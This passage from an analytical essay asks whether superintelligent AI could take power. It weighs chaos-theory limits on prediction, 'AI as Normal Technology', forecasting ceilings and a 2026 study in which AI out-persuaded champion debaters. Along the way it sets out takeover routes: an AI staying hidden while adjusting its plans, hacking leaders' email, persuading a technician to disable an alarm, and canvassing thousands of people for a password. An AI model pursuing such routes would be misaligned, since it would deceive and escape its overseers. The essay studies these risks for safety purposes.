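| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
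| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |

Chief executives of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would score in the top 0.1 percent.

Leaders can have only moderately high intelligence scores even if intelligence helps them succeed, as a commenter on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* pointed out. If leaders also need other qualities, selecting people for those qualities lowers the leaders' average intelligence score. Suppose success depends equally on ten unrelated traits, including intelligence and charisma, and the most successful 0.1 percent of people become leaders. Their intelligence will average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, even though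 an extra standard deviation of intelligence helps as much as one of charisma. An AI that was average in the other nine traits could match these leaders if its intelligence was about ten standard deviations above the mean. This assumes that intelligence keeps helping at the same rate far beyond the human range, and Swedish test scores are not evidence for or against that assumption.

Another reply accepts that an AI would have no advantage in long-range strategy but denies that this makes people safe. The AI would instead use short plans in areas where it was far ahead, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak and Edelman answer that people could use short-term AI systems to make their networks much more secure. This is a reasonable hope, but people would again need to know which of those systems to trust.

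### Twelve bounces

Chaos theory gives the argument about long-range plans a mathematical basis. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Let ε be the error in the first measurement, Δ the error at which a forecast becomes useless, and τ the characteristic time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.718. Then:

prediction horizon = τ × ln(Δ/ε)

A thousandfold gain in precision adds ln(1,000), or about 6.9, characteristic times to the prediction horizon, and another thousandfold gain adds only the same amount. That is about seven minutes for a system whose characteristic time is a minute, but nearly seven years for one whose characteristic time is a year, which could be a great advantage in a conflict.

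Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, analysed a ball bouncing between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are 5 centimetres. If two balls approach a disk on parallel paths 0.1 millimetres apart, its curved edge sends them off in slightly different directions, and they are at least 0.5 millimetres apart when they reach the next disk. Each bounce therefore multiplies any error in the ball's position by at least five.

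An error the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, grows fivefold with each bounce and reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12. By then nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming the ball much more precisely than this, so even a superintelligence could not predict more than 12 bounces. A person who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three, and the superintelligence would need equipment a million times more precise to predict nine more.

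AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's essay, uses pinball as an example of a task that has little headroom because it is so difficult that nobody can do it well. Tic-tac-toe has little headroom for the opposite reason.

Good pinball players can keep a ball in play for a very long time. Heninger explains that they avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up ramps that return it predictably. A commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that this defeats the argument, because Heninger had shown only that nobody can predict the ball, which doesn't rule out a high score. The commenter added that fast reactions can make up for poor predictions. A device that corrected the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce would keep the error from growing much beyond half a millimetre. Fusion researchers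 control chaotic plasmas in a similar way, with systems that are very fast but not very clever.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that if chaos made planning useless for an AI, it would make planning useless for humans too. People succeed by finding the predictable parts of the world, and there is no good reason to assume they have already found nearly all of them.

These replies show that an agent does not need to predict everything to get what it wants. An AI that could not forecast an election a year ahead could read the polls every day and adjust its messages. But it would need some means of influence that it could adjust, and enough time to see the effects. Politics also differs from pinball because other people respond to every move and may try to block it. An AI that has to stay hidden risks being detected each time it corrects its course.

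Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay. Much of chaos theory concerns systems that stay within fixed bounds, so a long-range forecast can give only how often each state occurs. But wealth and technology have kept growing. An AI might have no idea who will govern France in 20 years and still be confident that owning more factories and better technology would help it. Barak replied that a simple rule can capture such a trend about as well as a complicated one, and that the rest is noise. If he is right, people can see the value of factories as well as an AI can, though an AI might still be better at acquiring them.

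### Intelligence or power?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that discussions of superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Like Henrich, they attribute the power people have today to accumulated knowledge and technology, not better brains. They see AI as another technology that people can use.

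Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They accept that chess is an exception, because a person helping a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves. They attribute this to the program's speed of calculation, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people automate the fast parts and keep control of the overall system.

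Narayanan and Kapoor offer a good reply to the idea that greater ability automatically brings power. They want to limit the power of AI systems by giving each one only the access it needs, monitoring it and adding automatic cut-offs. They expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly, partly because of safety rules. But their analysis leaves out military AI, where the pressure to hand over decisions quickly might be greatest.

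AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the least cautious users will determine how fast AI is adopted. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, cites one survey in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The hospitals and ministries did not have to redesign anything first. These figures show that many people ask AI for advice, but not that they let it act without approval. Still, an AI that advises thousands of officials has some power even if the officials make every final decision.

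People with AI tools also share the gains only while the tools follow their instructions. In a company where AI does the engineering, the accounts and the security checks, the managers may have a lot of formal authority but no way to use it without the AI's cooperation.

### Is human forecasting close to the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that, if wrong, could count against their view. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think people are already close to the best possible performance in both areas, and that chance causes most of the remaining errors.

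The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, illustrates such a limit. For each question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening and nobody can learn anything that would improve on that figure.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
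|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |

A forecaster who says 60 percent already scores close to the best possible, so even a superintelligence could improve that score by only 0.01.

But the limit on prediction depends on what the forecaster can find out, just as choosing moves by flipping a fair coin protects a player only if the opponent cannot see the result. An AI that had broken into the email accounts of a country's leaders might predict a decision that outsiders could only guess at.

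AI Futures Project agrees that every domain has some error that nobody can remove, but sees no reason to put the limit on performance at the human level. It compares treating today's best performance as the limit to seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. In 1980, observers might have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and researchers then found ways of combining many people's forecasts that did better still.

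This history is a good reason to doubt that people have reached the limit of forecasting. It doesn't show how much improvement is left, and AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most fields are to theirs. The improvements also came largely from methods and tools that human forecasters could adopt, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

Forecasting tournaments can compare programs with people, but a single tournament is a weak test. If two forecasters answer 50 separate questions like the one in the table, one always saying 70 percent and the other 60 percent, the worse forecaster will still get the better score about 22 percent of the time. Telling the two apart reliably would take more than 300 such questions. So a program that wins one season of a tournament such as the Metaculus Cup may have been lucky, particularly if many programs entered, and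 a losing program may have been unlucky.

Even a small advantage in forecasting could add up for an AI that traded shares thousands of times a day, but it would matter much less to one whose plan depended on a single election.

### AI against champion debaters

The prediction about persuasion has had a much more direct test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something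 unrelated to politics.

The researchers gave the human persuaders several advantages. They chose one group through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters picked the topics, spent about eight hours preparing on full pay, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

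| Human persuaders | Number | Change in participants' agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems changed participants' agreement by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

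Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their deficit relative to the AI conversations in the same study fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but their own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Across the first two studies, the researchers estimated individual people's persuasiveness 318 times, and no estimate was higher than the AI average.

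### Persuasion by volume

In this contest, the debaters could find out why they lost to the AI systems. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

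Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. This correlation doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, but it fits the result of slowing the AI down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were linked about equally strongly with persuasion, and participants could barely tell them apart.

So the AI won with a strategy that people would recognise as effective. The debaters knew what it was doing but could not type fast enough to copy it. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed rarely matters in real tasks. But the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters could not use prepared passages or get help from an AI. People with such tools might have matched the AI's volume.

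In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These results count against the general idea behind the prediction about persuasion, since the AI clearly beat trained and well-paid humans. They do not refute its exact wording, which concerns acts against a person's own interest, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. Neither experiment shows whether an AI could persuade a technician to disable an alarm if the technician knew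 they might lose their job for it.

Most of the effect also disappeared. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants about the policies again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants made a new choice about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

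Even a brief change of mind can be enough if it comes just before a vote or leads the person to do something irreversible the same day. An AI might also need to persuade only one person with the right password, and it could approach many. If each of 5,000 people had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree would be over 99 percent. But nearly all would refuse, and some would probably report the attempt.

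### Who got the better deal?

In a negotiation, the weaker side may do badly without finding out. Suppose a seller will accept anything above £60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to £100. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have £40 to divide. A skilled buyer who gets the bicycle for £62 takes £38 of that £40. The seller, who does not know the buyer's limit, may be pleased to have made £2 more than their minimum.

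If the seller knows the bicycle is worth £60 to them and can walk away, even a superintelligent buyer cannot push the price below that. This keeps people from ending up worse off than if they had made no deal, but they can still fall steadily behind. If an AI took £38 of every £40 gained in thousands of deals, it would soon have far more money than the people it traded with, even though they had all agreed to the terms.

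The seller is also safe only while they keep their limit at £60. A persuasive buyer could get them to lower it by convincing them that the frame was cracked or that no other buyer would come. The seller could check these claims by asking a mechanic or getting another offer, but a country negotiating over an unfamiliar technology might have nobody else to ask.

### Campaigns with opponents

Political campaigns last for months, and usually someone argues for the other side. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had one conversation about a policy in each study and heard only one side. A campaign could be much more powerful than these results suggest if repeated conversations kept the effect from fading, or weaker if people got bored or suspicious.

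A long campaign would also need people's attention. Giving 10 million voters one 14-minute conversation each would take about 2.3 million hours. Ten thousand human canvassers could do it in about six weeks of full-time work, while an AI with enough computers could talk to all the voters at once. But voters at home could ignore the AI or close the chat, whereas the participants in the experiments had volunteered and were paid about £12 an hour.

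Organised opponents could warn people about an AI's methods, check its claims or offer arguments of their own. They might not need to be as persuasive as the AI, because a group that only wants to stop a change can succeed by keeping enough people undecided, much as weaker sides have won wars by holding out. Their side would also include friends, doctors and local leaders whom people already trust. The experiments paired strangers, so they are weak evidence of how an AI would do against a trusted friend.

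If both sides in a campaign used equally persuasive AI systems, their efforts might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the systems could then give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. In a conflict between people and an AI, a similar problem would arise if the people's best persuader was another copy of their opponent. They might have to rely on an older or smaller model they trusted more, and nobody has tested how well such a model would compete with a stronger one over several months.
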